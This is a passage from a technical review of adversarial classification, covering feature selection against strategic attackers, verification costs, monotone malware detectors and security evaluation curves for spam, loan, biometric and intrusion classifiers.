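| Two | 2 and 5 | 2.0%, then 23.4% | 1 and 2 | 7.7%, then 12.5% |
| Three | 2, 4 and 5 | 1.0%, then 23.5% | 1, 2 and 3 | 5.9%, then 10.7% |

The paper's text lists features 4 and 5 as the best pair at the start, but its results show an error of 2.3% for that pair. Of the ten sets of three features, the one that started with the lowest error finished with the highest. The set that finished best had started with the second-highest error.

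Feature 5 carried the heaviest penalty and feature 1 the lightest, so penalties alone don't explain the result. Bad items averaged 3.5 on feature 5 and good ones 5.5. Multiplying the bad values by 1.5 nearly closed the gap and took less than a fifth of the attacker's profit. On feature 1, the bad items were far more spread out than the good ones. Multiplying their values by more than 1 spreads them out further, and multiplying by less than 1 moves their average away from the good items' average, so the attacker left them almost unchanged. Like the third feature in the earlier example, feature 1 held up because the attacker was limited, in this case to multiplying values, and that limit may not exist in practice.

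Adding a feature doesn't always help. Features 1 and 5 together had an error of 14.6% after manipulation, and adding feature 4 raised it to 14.8%. More information can't make the best possible classifier worse on fixed data, but it can here because the attacker changes the data again.

All five features together did best, with an error of 6.1% after manipulation, but this figure is probably too optimistic. The simulation divides a profit of 1 equally among the features in use but leaves the penalties unchanged, so each extra feature makes the others less profitable to change. The attacker doubles feature 4's values when it is the only feature but multiplies them by only 1.2 when it is one of five, because the penalty for doubling them would equal that feature's whole share of the profit. An attacker who considered all five features together might accept that penalty to get more items through.

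A second simulation, closer to spam filtering, had 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a certain phrase. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared all 2,300 sets of three features. Four fifths of messages were bad, and a false positive counted as much as three misses. After manipulation, the sets had errors ranging from 5.1% to 50.7%, and the best 50 were all below 10%.

Before manipulation, the set that finished last had an error of about 0.4%, calculated from the reported frequencies, compared with 1.3% for the set that finished first. One of the last-place set's features appeared in 99% of bad messages and 1% of good ones, but the penalty for removing it was light, and attackers reduced its frequency in bad messages to about 15%. The filter then missed 60% of bad messages. The winning set had much heavier penalties, so attackers removed each of its features from no more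 than 30% of the messages that had it. The filter could therefore block any message with even one of the three features, and it missed fewer than 5% of bad messages.

The choice of features matters here only because the defender can tolerate some false positives. If attackers make every feature as rare in bad messages as in good ones, the classifier can only pass everything or block everything, as with the blacklisted phrase. When four fifths of messages are bad, it passes everything once a false positive counts as much as four misses. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues expect that most feature sets would then have the same 80% error, so choosing among them would make no difference.

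### A test on real loans

Their only test on real data used records they downloaded in February 2010 from LendingClub, an online company that arranged loans of $1,000 to $25,000. Each application had 15 usable features, including income, home ownership, credit score and past delinquencies. The good class consisted of loans that borrowers had repaid or were repaying on time. The bad class included loans that the company had written off or that had payments more than 30 days late. After cleaning, 5,850 records remained, about half in each class.

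To simulate manipulation, they divided each numerical feature into ten levels, with a tenth of applicants in each. Suppose that the attacker moves a share $f_{ij}$ of bad applicants from level $i$ to level $j$, at a cost of $d_{ij}$ each. Let $y_i$ be the share of bad applicants at level $i$ afterwards, $q_i$ the share of good applicants there, and $u$ the profit from a loan. A classifier that saw only this feature would accept applicants at level $i$ if $y_i<q_i$, so the attacker maximises

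$$u\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i<q_i]\,y_i-\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}.$$

They set $u$ to the average loan request, $8,979, and solved this problem for each feature. They then altered the bad applications accordingly and trained a new naive Bayes classifier on the resulting data.

| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before manipulation | 89.95% |
| Every feature free to change | 61.25% |
| Five credit-history features cost $500 per level | 72.28% |
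| Only the best half of the features | 70.92% |

(Their text gives the second figure as 61.52%.) Guessing would be right about half the time. For the last row, they ranked the features by how accurate each was on its own after manipulation and kept the top half, which reduced accuracy only slightly. They concluded that the lender didn't need to prepare for the worst case.

The study's most serious weakness is its data. There were too few bad loans, so Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues added applications that LendingClub had removed, for instance because the applicant had refused to supply employment details. Some of these applicants may have been creditworthy. To make them look like bad risks, the researchers cut their incomes to a third, tripled their debt-to-income ratios and their use of available credit, and lowered their credit scores by three bands. The 89.95% therefore partly measures how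 well a classifier can recognise these edits. Two of the edited features, credit score and use of credit, were also among the five that were hard to change in the third situation, so some of the eleven points that the penalties appeared to save may come from protecting differences that the researchers had created.

They also assumed the penalties rather than measuring them. They tried $300, $400 and $600 per level as well and found similar results, which they took as a sign that the exact figure doesn't matter much. But even at $600, moving an applicant up nine levels costs $5,400, less than the $8,979 loan. None of the four penalties made changing a single feature unprofitable, so the comparison shows little about penalties that would. The method also compares the cost of changing each feature separately with the whole loan. A borrower who moved all five protected features up four levels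 at $500 per level would spend $10,000 to obtain $8,979.

Finally, the study has no result for the half of the features that were most accurate before manipulation, so we can't tell from these loans whether selection by equilibrium error works better than ordinary selection. The evidence that it does comes from the simulations.

### Making a feature harder to fake

A defender can raise the penalty for falsifying a feature by verifying it. LendingClub checked applicants' credit reports and sometimes asked for proof of employment, but it never verified home ownership, so anyone could falsely claim to own a home without penalty. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest modeling verification as a higher penalty and solving the game again to see whether the improvement would justify the expense.

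Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, worked out how much checking this takes. In their model, an applicant's score falls short of the threshold by $g_0$. Faking feature $j$ costs $c_j$ per unit, and each unit adds $w_j$ to the score. The lender detects the lie with probability $p_j$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between what acceptance is worth to the applicant and what happens if the lender catches the lie. The full price of faking the feature is then

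$$\frac{g_0c_j}{w_j}+p_j\Delta.$$

In their example, acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so the difference, $\Delta$, is 2. Honestly earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6, overstating income costs 0.3 and inventing assets costs 0.2. If the lender detects 5% of lies, the expected costs of the two lies are 0.4 and 0.3, so the applicant invents assets. If it detects 40%, they rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. Detecting 20% of lies would be enough to make inventing assets cost as much as earning the credential.

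A professional fraudster may have no honest alternative and will keep lying until the lie costs as much as acceptance is worth. For invented assets, the cost reaches that level when the probability of detection is 40%. The same check can therefore deter an ordinary applicant who is tempted to exaggerate but not a professional fraudster.

The classifier affects how much checking is necessary. If the lender doubles the weight on assets, a lie half as large closes the same gap. The lie's cost before checks falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the lender has to detect 25% of lies instead of 20% to deter the ordinary applicant. Defenders therefore have to decide which features to use and how often to check them together. With enough checking, a feature that is informative but easy to fake can go back into the classifier, whereas a defender who can only adjust weights has to reduce its influence or drop it.

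Checks cost money and sometimes lead to false accusations against honest people, so more checking isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the combined welfare of lender and applicants is highest when checks are just frequent enough to deter lying. Applicants respond only to the product $p_j\Delta$, so rare checks with severe punishments deter them as well as frequent checks with mild ones. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks, which cost less, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks with mild punishments.

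Dividing a fixed inspection budget can also be difficult. A fraudster who can fake either of two features gives up only if the lender checks both often enough, and different fraudsters may have different options. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best division is NP-hard in general. An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), shows that the best policy for choosing whom to audit is simple when everyone above a threshold receives a benefit, but much harder to find when the number of places is limited.

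Verification also needs a fact to check. A lender can ask for the deeds to a house, but a spammer chooses the wording of an email, so there is nothing to check it against. For features like that, any penalty for manipulation has to come from what the attacker loses by it, such as sales when the message becomes less persuasive.

### Measuring what manipulation costs

The most direct way to find out how easily people can change a feature is to pay them to do it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where many lenders calculate credit scores from how applicants use their phones. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, but not the content of calls or messages. In some weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as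 3 shillings for each text sent.

Each extra cent paid per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. Each extra cent paid per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than measures of variability. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate these features found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

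These differences between people matter as much as the average cost. In the researchers' model, the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change, so a person $i$ who faces a rule with weights $\beta$ moves from natural behaviour $\underline{x}_i$ to

$$x_i^*=\underline{x}_i+C_i^{-1}\beta,$$

where the matrix $C_i$ describes that person's costs. If everyone had the same costs, everyone would shift by the same amount and the defender could simply subtract it. When costs differ, a high value may mean that a person has the quality the defender is looking for, or only that the person is good at faking it. The equilibrium examples above leave this problem out, because every attacker in them faces the same penalties.

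The later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), compares this approach with LASSO, a common method that simplifies a model by shrinking its weights and dropping less useful features. In a simulation with two features, the first predicted the outcome better but was easier to manipulate. As the researchers made LASSO stricter, it dropped the second feature and kept the first. Their method, which chooses the weights that will predict best after people react to the model, shifted weight to the second.

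In another simulation, a standard linear model had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining didn't solve the problem, because the model kept switching between two bad sets of weights. The manipulation-robust model's error was much higher on the original data, at 7.3, but only 6.9 after people responded.

The final stage of the Kenyan experiment tested both kinds of rule on real people. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income, and the researchers told some of them how the rule worked. The robust rules were more accurate on average. Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the robust rules by 9.3%. The researchers fixed the rules before anyone responded, so the manipulators moved last, unlike in the equilibrium studies. This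 makes the experiment stronger evidence than the loan data. However, phone use predicted some of the target characteristics poorly, and in the 2020 version it explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The participants were also ordinary people responding to small rewards, and professional fraudsters might find easier ways to manipulate the rules.

Defenders can sometimes look up what it costs to fake a feature. Many websites ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and some companies sell these confirmations in bulk to people who want fake accounts. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reported that, over a year, prices averaged $4.93 for a Japanese number, $0.26 for an American one and $0.10 for a British one. The researchers attribute the high price in Japan to the cost of SIM cards and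 to rules that require photo identification. A confirmed Japanese number is therefore much better evidence of a real person than a confirmed British one, even though the classifier records the same feature for both.

List prices can be misleading, however. When the Cambridge researchers tried to confirm fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. Prices also move with demand, rising by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts in the month before national elections.

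In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove that for many kinds of cost, even a small error in the estimated cost of manipulation can, in the worst case, leave a classifier no more useful than a trivial one. They recommend specifying a range of plausible costs and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case result within that range. Applied to feature selection, this would favour a set of features that performs reasonably well at every plausible penalty over one that performs best at a single assumed penalty.

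How hard a feature is to manipulate may also change because of the classifier. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models university admissions based on test scores and extracurricular activities, where the university's earlier decisions affect how hard each is to manipulate later. In its simulations, a classifier that anticipated this effect was more accurate than one that treated that difficulty as fixed. Such an effect could also arise in security. For example, once many websites required a confirmed phone number, it became worthwhile to run banks of thousands of SIM cards and sell confirmations for a few cents each.

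## Limiting what manipulated features can do

Ranking features by their equilibrium error requires estimating how hard each one is for attackers to change, and these estimates are often poor. A defender can also build the classifier so that manipulating any one feature does little damage. Researchers have tried using fewer features, spreading the weight over more of them, and restricting the direction in which each may move the suspicion score. Most of this work assumes that the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker then looks for a way to evade it.

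### Preparing for features to disappear

A word that identifies spam today may be missing tomorrow because the news has changed or spammers have stopped using it. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) imagined an opponent who sees the classifier and then deletes the $K$ most useful features from each item. They looked for the classifier with the smallest error against this opponent.

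Their classifier adds up weighted features. Let $x_i$ be the features of training item $i$, let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the item is bad and $-1$ if it is good, and let $w$ be the weights. Feature $j$ then contributes $y_iw_jx_{ij}$ towards the right answer, and the sum of these contributions is the item's margin. An ordinary support vector machine penalises every item whose margin is below 1. Globerson and Roweis first subtract $s_i$, the sum of the $K$ largest contributions, since those are the ones the opponent would delete:

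$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\{0,\ 1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+s_i\}.$$

The first term discourages large weights, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose two spam filters each start a message at −2 points and block it if the total is above zero. In the first filter, one word in a spam message adds 5 points and another adds 1. In the second, six words in the same message add 1 point each. Both filters give the message 4 points and block it. If the spammer deletes the highest-scoring word, the first filter's total drops to −1 and the message passes, while the second filter's total drops only to 3 and the message is still blocked. With $K=1$, the formula gives this message a penalty of 2 under the first filter and none under the second, so it favours spreading the weight across words.

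Trying every possible deletion would take far too long, but Globerson and Roweis showed that the problem can be rewritten as a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. In 2006, solving it was practical for about a thousand items with a thousand features.

They tested the method on 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, training on only 50 of the emails. It made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine even when nobody deleted any terms, perhaps because the ordinary one overfitted the small sample. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's own mailbox, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deletions. After that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

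These tests were milder than the deletions the formula prepares for. The researchers deleted features at random, and they chose $K$ using other emails with the same number of deletions. A spammer would choose which features to delete, and the defender wouldn't know how many to expect. The formula is too pessimistic for security in one way, because it also guards against the loss of innocent words from honest mail, which a spammer can't alter. But it doesn't account for spammers adding words.

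### Choosing features for accuracy and security together

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, which first appeared in a journal in 2016, kept the ordinary classifier and changed the way of choosing its features. Let $\theta_k$ be 1 if the defender selects feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. Let $G(\theta)$ be the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and $S(\theta)$ the average number of changes that a bad item needs in order to pass. The defender who wants $m$ features chooses

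$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ G(\theta)+\lambda S(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\theta_k=m.$$

The search can start with no features and add one at a time, or start with all of them and remove one at a time. At each step, the program retrains the classifier for each candidate, measures its accuracy and simulates an attack on it. It then divides each candidate's $S$ by the largest $S$ found at that step. With $\lambda=0.5$, a candidate that takes twice as many changes to evade as another is preferred unless its accuracy is more than 25 points lower. This allows a large loss of accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues only considered values of $\lambda$ that lowered the detection rate by at most one point when nobody attacked.

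They tested spam filtering on a collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails, and narrowed more than 20,000 words to 500. They then drew 2,500 emails for training and 2,500 for testing, and repeated this five times. The simulated spammer could insert or disguise up to 20 words. Without an attack, filters using their feature sets did about as well as filters using ordinary sets of the same size. Under attack, the filters using their sets always caught significantly more spam, with the false positive rate held at 1%. But a spammer who could change 20 words still got past them almost every time. This was true even when the spammer planned the attack against a substitute filter trained on 500 emails, provided the spammer knew which words the real filter used.

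A second test used 5,993 malicious and 5,591 harmless PDF files, with counts of 114 structural keywords as features. Attackers could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any, because removing an object may corrupt the file. The new method again did better in most cases, though against a fully informed attacker few of the differences were statistically significant. It mainly picked keywords that were more common in malicious files, and an attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts to a normal level.

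Zhang and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut, which is to skip the simulated attacks and judge how hard a filter is to evade by how evenly it spreads its weights. Across 200 linear filters, evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed to evade them. This doesn't refute Globerson and Roweis, whose method spreads weight over the features that each item contains. A filter can have very even weights overall and still depend on two words in a particular message. The 200 filters also came from the same training method, so they may not have differed enough in evenness for its effect to show.

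### When fewer features make evasion easier

If "money" was common in past spam and "cash" was rare, ordinary feature selection may keep "money" and drop "cash". A spammer can then write "cash" instead of "money" and lose nothing. Li and Vorobeychik called this cross-substitution in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), and showed that it makes small feature sets risky.

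Earlier work, starting with Lowd and Meek, measured how much a spammer altered a message by adding up the changes to individual features. This counts swapping one word for another as two changes, since one word disappears and another appears. Li and Vorobeychik grouped equivalent features into classes, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a letter or two, and counted swaps within a class as no change. The spammer had a limited number of queries and a limit on total change, and sent the original message if no disguise fell within that limit. Many more disguises fall within the limit when swaps within a class don't count.

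The experiments tested four kinds of classifier on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements, with varying numbers of features. For the larger email collection, the features were the 5 to 1,000 words whose frequencies differed most between spam and other mail. Without an attacker, the error was typically lowest with a moderate number of words. The best number of words tended to be higher when there was an attacker, and the error could be much larger, particularly if the attacker could replace words with equivalents.

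One of their remedies replaces each class of equivalents with a single feature that records whether any member is present, so swapping "money" for "cash" changes nothing. This often worked well on the larger email collection but poorly on the smaller one. Their other remedy models the contest as a game in which the defender commits to a linear classifier and many spammers respond. A penalty pushes weights to zero, so solving the game also determines how many features to keep. This method had the lowest error in every case they evaluated, and it kept more features as they allowed the spammers more queries. However, the spammers in the main comparison had only 5 or 10 queries, while Lowd and Meek's had made tens of thousands.

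These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who compared feature sets of the same size, whereas Li and Vorobeychik compared sets of different sizes, chosen by a rule that ignored attackers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that ordinary feature selection can make a classifier easier to evade. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that a lender could drop half its features with little loss after manipulation, but their borrowers couldn't replace a feature the lender used with one it didn't. Dropping a feature is therefore dangerous if it gives attackers a new alternative and fairly safe otherwise. Globerson and Roweis keep all the features at the start and ask how much worse the classifier would perform if some disappeared.

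### Features that an attack cannot do without

Some features have no substitute. A PDF that attacks a computer by running a script, for example, has to contain the script in some form. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) calls a feature conserved if attackers cannot change it "unilaterally" without breaking the malicious function. Under this definition, they might still be able to drop the feature by changing others at the same time, for instance by moving the script to a different kind of object.

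The usual way to harden a classifier is to train it against simulated attackers who change feature values directly and are penalized more for larger changes. These attackers may delete things that real malware needs, so the defender prepares for attacks that can't happen. The study tested the resulting detectors against attacks that used actual PDF malware. Hardening was effective for detectors that examine a file's content but had limited effect for those that examine its structure. Both kinds performed significantly better when the simulated attackers could not change conserved features, the ones malware needs to function. Classifiers hardened against these simulated attackers also withstood a wider variety of real attacks than classifiers tuned to a single real attack.

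A conserved feature guarantees that some evidence remains in the file, but the classifier may still label the file benign. An attacker may be able to add enough benign features to outweigh that evidence, as good-word attacks do with spam filters.

### Scores that added features cannot lower

A monotone classifier removes that possibility. Write $x\le x'$ if every feature of $x'$ is at least as large as the same feature of $x$. The classifier's score $f$ is monotone if

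$$x\le x'\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x)\le f(x').$$

An attacker who can only add features turns $x$ into some $x'$ with $x\le x'$, so the score cannot fall. If the classifier flagged the original, it flags every altered version, however many features the attacker adds and however much the attacker knows. Moving last therefore doesn't help the attacker. As Microsoft explains on its security blog, an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade detection.

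The guarantee is only useful if the features are easy to change in one direction and hard to change in the other. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, checked 13 categories of features for Windows programs for this property. A malware author can easily make a program load an extra software library, but can't easily stop it loading one that it needs. Anyone can strip Microsoft's signature from a file, but malware authors can hardly obtain one, so the researchers used a feature that is 1 when the signature is missing. They replaced exact counts of file operations with features such as "at least 32 files opened". They also merged the names of packers (tools that hide a program's contents) into one feature that records whether the program's author used any, since it is easy to switch from one packer to another.

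They dropped features that attackers can change in either direction, including the internet addresses a program contacts and most details in its header. This left about 100,000 of 200,000 features. They then trained a large collection of decision trees, constrained so that no feature could lower the score.

The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and covered 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. For each of five dates, the researchers trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier that used all the features caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The gap combines the effects of the monotone constraint and of using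 fewer features, and the study has no result for an ordinary classifier with the smaller feature set that would separate them.

Combining the two classifiers recovered the loss. The combination flags a program if either classifier does, with both set more strictly to keep the total false positive rate near 1%. Averaged over the five dates, it caught 75% of malware, as much as the ordinary classifier alone. Its monotone half caught 56%, and attackers who only add features can't evade it. The combination therefore does worse than the monotone classifier alone only under attack, when a defender can count on catching 56% of malware rather than 62%.

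Monotonicity doesn't protect a classifier from ordinary drift. The monotone classifier trained on scans up to March 2013 caught 57% of the malware in the next scans but only 44% in the June 2014 scans, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the suspicion score, so malware can't offset suspicious actions with a burst of harmless activity. But the scores of harmless programs can also only rise the longer they run.

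### The price of the constraint

Monotone classifiers lose accuracy because they can't use evidence that a sample is benign. Suppose a malicious app can send text messages and does little else, while a benign messaging app can do the same and also has a contact list and a calendar. A monotone classifier with those features must give the benign app at least as high a score as the malicious one, so any threshold that catches the malicious app also blocks the benign one.

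Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, presented MalSets, a malware detector designed to reduce this loss. They tested it on 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2024, counting an app as malware if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, tuned it on those from the next six months, and tested it on those from the last 30 months. Every month, each detector learned from the correct labels for the 400 new apps it was least sure about.

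They measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\mathrm{DR}}{\text{precision}+\mathrm{DR}}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}.$$

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The email detector at the start, with a precision of 83% and a detection rate of 90%, has an F1 of 86.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malware, so a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 17.

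The features are strings found in an app's files, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. DeepDrebin, a standard neural network for detecting malware, assigns 200 learned weights to each string and adds up the weights of the strings present. Negative weights from innocent strings can cancel positive ones from malicious strings. If the defender forces every weight in the network to be zero or positive, nothing cancels, but many weak signs of malware can now add up to as much as one strong sign.

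MalSets doesn't add the numbers up. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps only the largest number that any string produces. Let $S$ be the set of strings in an app and $\phi_j(s)$ the $j$-th number for string $s$. The suspicion score is then

$$f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge0.$$

Adding strings to $S$ can't lower any maximum, and no weight $w_j$ is negative, so the score can't fall. Only these final weights need a constraint. The weights in the network that computes $\phi$ can take any value.

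### Attacks on the Android detectors

All five attacks in the study graft pieces of code from harmless apps onto malware, up to 100 pieces per app. One attacker picks pieces blindly. Another picks at random from those that add at least one feature the detector uses. A third keeps a piece only if it lowers the detector's score, and a fourth uses the detector's outputs to guide a more elaborate search. The fifth, a white-box attacker, always adds the piece that lowers the score most. An attack succeeds if the modified app evades a detector that caught the original. Averaged over the detectors without a monotone guarantee, blind grafting succeeded 62% of the time and the white-box attack 96%.

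Herzog and colleagues first measured every detector without an attacker. They then attacked the malware that each detector caught each month, but kept the altered apps out of its training data. In the last setting, the white-box attacker altered malware from January 2022 onwards, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the pool from which the detector received its 400 labels a month. The attacker either stopped as soon as an app evaded detection, or continued until the detector's confidence in the wrong answer was so high that the app was unlikely to be selected for labelling.

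| Detector | F1, no attack | White-box success, no retraining on attacks | F1, retraining, attacker stops early | F1, retraining, attacker avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| DeepDrebin, no negative weights | 13.1 | 0% | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Sec-SVM (linear, limited weights) | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 | 5.4 |
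| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Sec-SVM limits the size of every weight so that no feature counts for too much, an idea close to Globerson and Roweis's. The white-box attack still evaded it every time. Spreading the weight across features forces an attacker to make more changes, but this does little to stop one who can add a hundred pieces of code.

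Forcing all of DeepDrebin's weights to be zero or positive stopped the attacks but reduced its F1 to 13.1, which is worse than flagging every app. Constraining only its last layer didn't work at all, since innocent strings could still cancel malicious ones earlier in the network. The monotone decision trees, adapted from Incer and colleagues' method, did better but were still far behind MalSets.

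The zeros in the table follow from the mathematics, so no attack of this kind could have produced another result. The experiment also shows that the constraint lowers MalSets' F1 by about 10 points when nobody attacks. But the unconstrained version's F1 falls to 36.7, slightly below that of MalSets, once it has to learn from attacked apps, and to 30.3 if attackers also avoid having their apps labelled. Retraining did reduce the white-box attacker's success against it from 96.5% to 24.5%. A defender who expects few attackers of this kind would therefore do better with the unconstrained version, and one who expects most malware authors to use the white-box attack would do better with MalSets.

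Part of MalSets' advantage over other monotone detectors comes from using more features. The others use a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets can use new strings because it passes every string through a general-purpose language model that turns text into numbers. With the fixed list, 32% of the malware had no visible feature that would let a monotone detector score it above some harmless app, compared with 3% with all the strings. The language model may not be essential, since a variant that used a fixed list of 100,000 strings instead had an F1 of 40.5, though its confidence estimates were less reliable.

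The study covers one app store and leaves out attackers who corrupt the training data, for example by putting malicious-looking strings into harmless apps to teach the detector to ignore those strings. It also leaves out attackers who remove or obfuscate features, although Herzog and colleagues cite work showing that both are feasible on Android. The guarantee also doesn't cover replacing one feature with another, as in cross-substitution, because that removes the first feature. Incer and colleagues dropped internet addresses from their monotone classifier for this reason. MalSets uses every string in the app, including web addresses and the names developers give to an app's components, and a malware author may be able to change many of these without affecting what the malware does.

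## Measuring performance as simulated attacks grow stronger

A monotone classifier withstands attackers who only add features, however many they add. Most classifiers have no such guarantee, and they catch fewer bad items as attackers make larger changes. Equilibrium analysis can predict how large the changes will be, but only if the evaluator knows what attackers gain and lose by making them. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed a procedure that doesn't need this information. The evaluator simulates attacks of increasing strength, measures the classifier's performance at each strength and plots the results. Biggio and Roli later called such a plot a security evaluation curve.

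### Describing the attacker

Developers are meant to follow the procedure while designing the classifier, before any real attacker has seen it. They start by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal may be to get bad items through, to make the classifier block honest users or to extract private information from it. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the type of classifier, its learned parameters and any feedback it gives. Capability covers which items and features the attacker can change, by how much, and whether the changes reach the training data. The strategy is whichever of these possible changes best serves the goal.

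Biggio and colleagues worked through three examples.

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get as much spam through as possible | Pass as one particular user | Get as many later intrusions through as possible |
| Knowledge | Everything about the filter | The user's identity and which traits the system checks | The features and the type of classifier |
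| Capability | Change up to $n$ words in each spam message | Fake one of the two traits | Add packets to the training data, up to half of the total |
| Strategy | Change the words with the largest weights | Present a perfect copy of the user's face or fingerprint | Send harmless packets that resemble the planned intrusions |

### Building the attacked data

The next step is to turn this description into data. Suppose the attacker applies a transformation $T$ to a share $\alpha$ of the bad items. In the notation used earlier, bad items as a whole now follow

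$$f_b^{\alpha}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,f_b(x)+\alpha\,f_b^{T}(x).$$

The developer chooses the base rate, $\alpha$ and $T$ separately for the training set and the test set. Evasion changes only the test set. If the attacker can also alter good items, a formula of the same kind applies to them.

The developer splits the original data into training and test items as usual and prepares a pool of altered items. A program then fills the new test set one item at a time. It first draws a class, good or bad, according to the base rate. It then determines at random, with probability $\alpha$ for bad items, whether the attacker has altered the item. Finally, it draws an item from the altered pool or the original data, with replacement. The developer can repeat this process with several splits and average the results.

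A large test set built in this way may contain less evidence than its size suggests. If the attack changes each of 200 bad items in one fixed way, there are only 200 different altered items, however often the program draws from them. For some attacks on training data, the program has to create examples one at a time, because the most damaging next example depends on those already in the set.

### Eight spam filters with the same score

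For the spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained filters on the first 10,000 emails from the collection that Zhang and colleagues later used for feature selection, and tested them on the next 10,000. They compared two kinds of linear filter, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

Let $x_j$ be 1 if word $j$ appears in a message and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be its weight. The attacker looks for the altered message $x'$ with the lowest suspicion score that differs from $x$ in at most $n$ words:

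$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_j w_j x'_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j |x'_j-x_j|\le n.$$

The solution is for the attacker to go through the vocabulary in decreasing order of absolute weight, disguising any incriminating word that is present and inserting any innocent word that is missing, and to stop after $n$ changes.

The researchers scored each filter by the area under its ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%. Without an attack, all eight filters scored about the same. As the number of changed words, $n$, rose, their scores fell at very different rates, reaching zero between 30 and 50 words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, so a developer could have gained security without losing accuracy. Testing only at zero or 50 changes would have shown almost no difference between the filters. The experiment altered lists of features rather than real emails,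 so it doesn't show whether a message with 40 changed words would still persuade people to buy.

### Fake fingerprints and planted packets

The second experiment tested the common belief that an impostor would have to fake both a face and a fingerprint to fool a system that checks both. The data were similarity scores for 517 people, each compared once with their own record and once with everybody else's. To simulate a perfect fake, Biggio and colleagues replaced one of an impostor's two scores with a score the real user had obtained.

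At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system normally accepts 0.1% of impostors. It accepted about 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The system multiplies the evidence from the two traits, so a very good fingerprint match can make up for a face that doesn't match. The researchers admit that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. The experiment also tested only this strongest attack, so it doesn't show how the system performs against weaker ones.

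In the third experiment, the attack reversed the ranking of the two classifiers. Like PAYL, the detector flags packets with an unusual mix of byte values, and it learns what is normal from recent web traffic. An attacker can therefore take a packet from a planned intrusion, shuffle its bytes so that it does nothing, and send it while the detector is collecting training data. The shuffled packet has the same features as the original.

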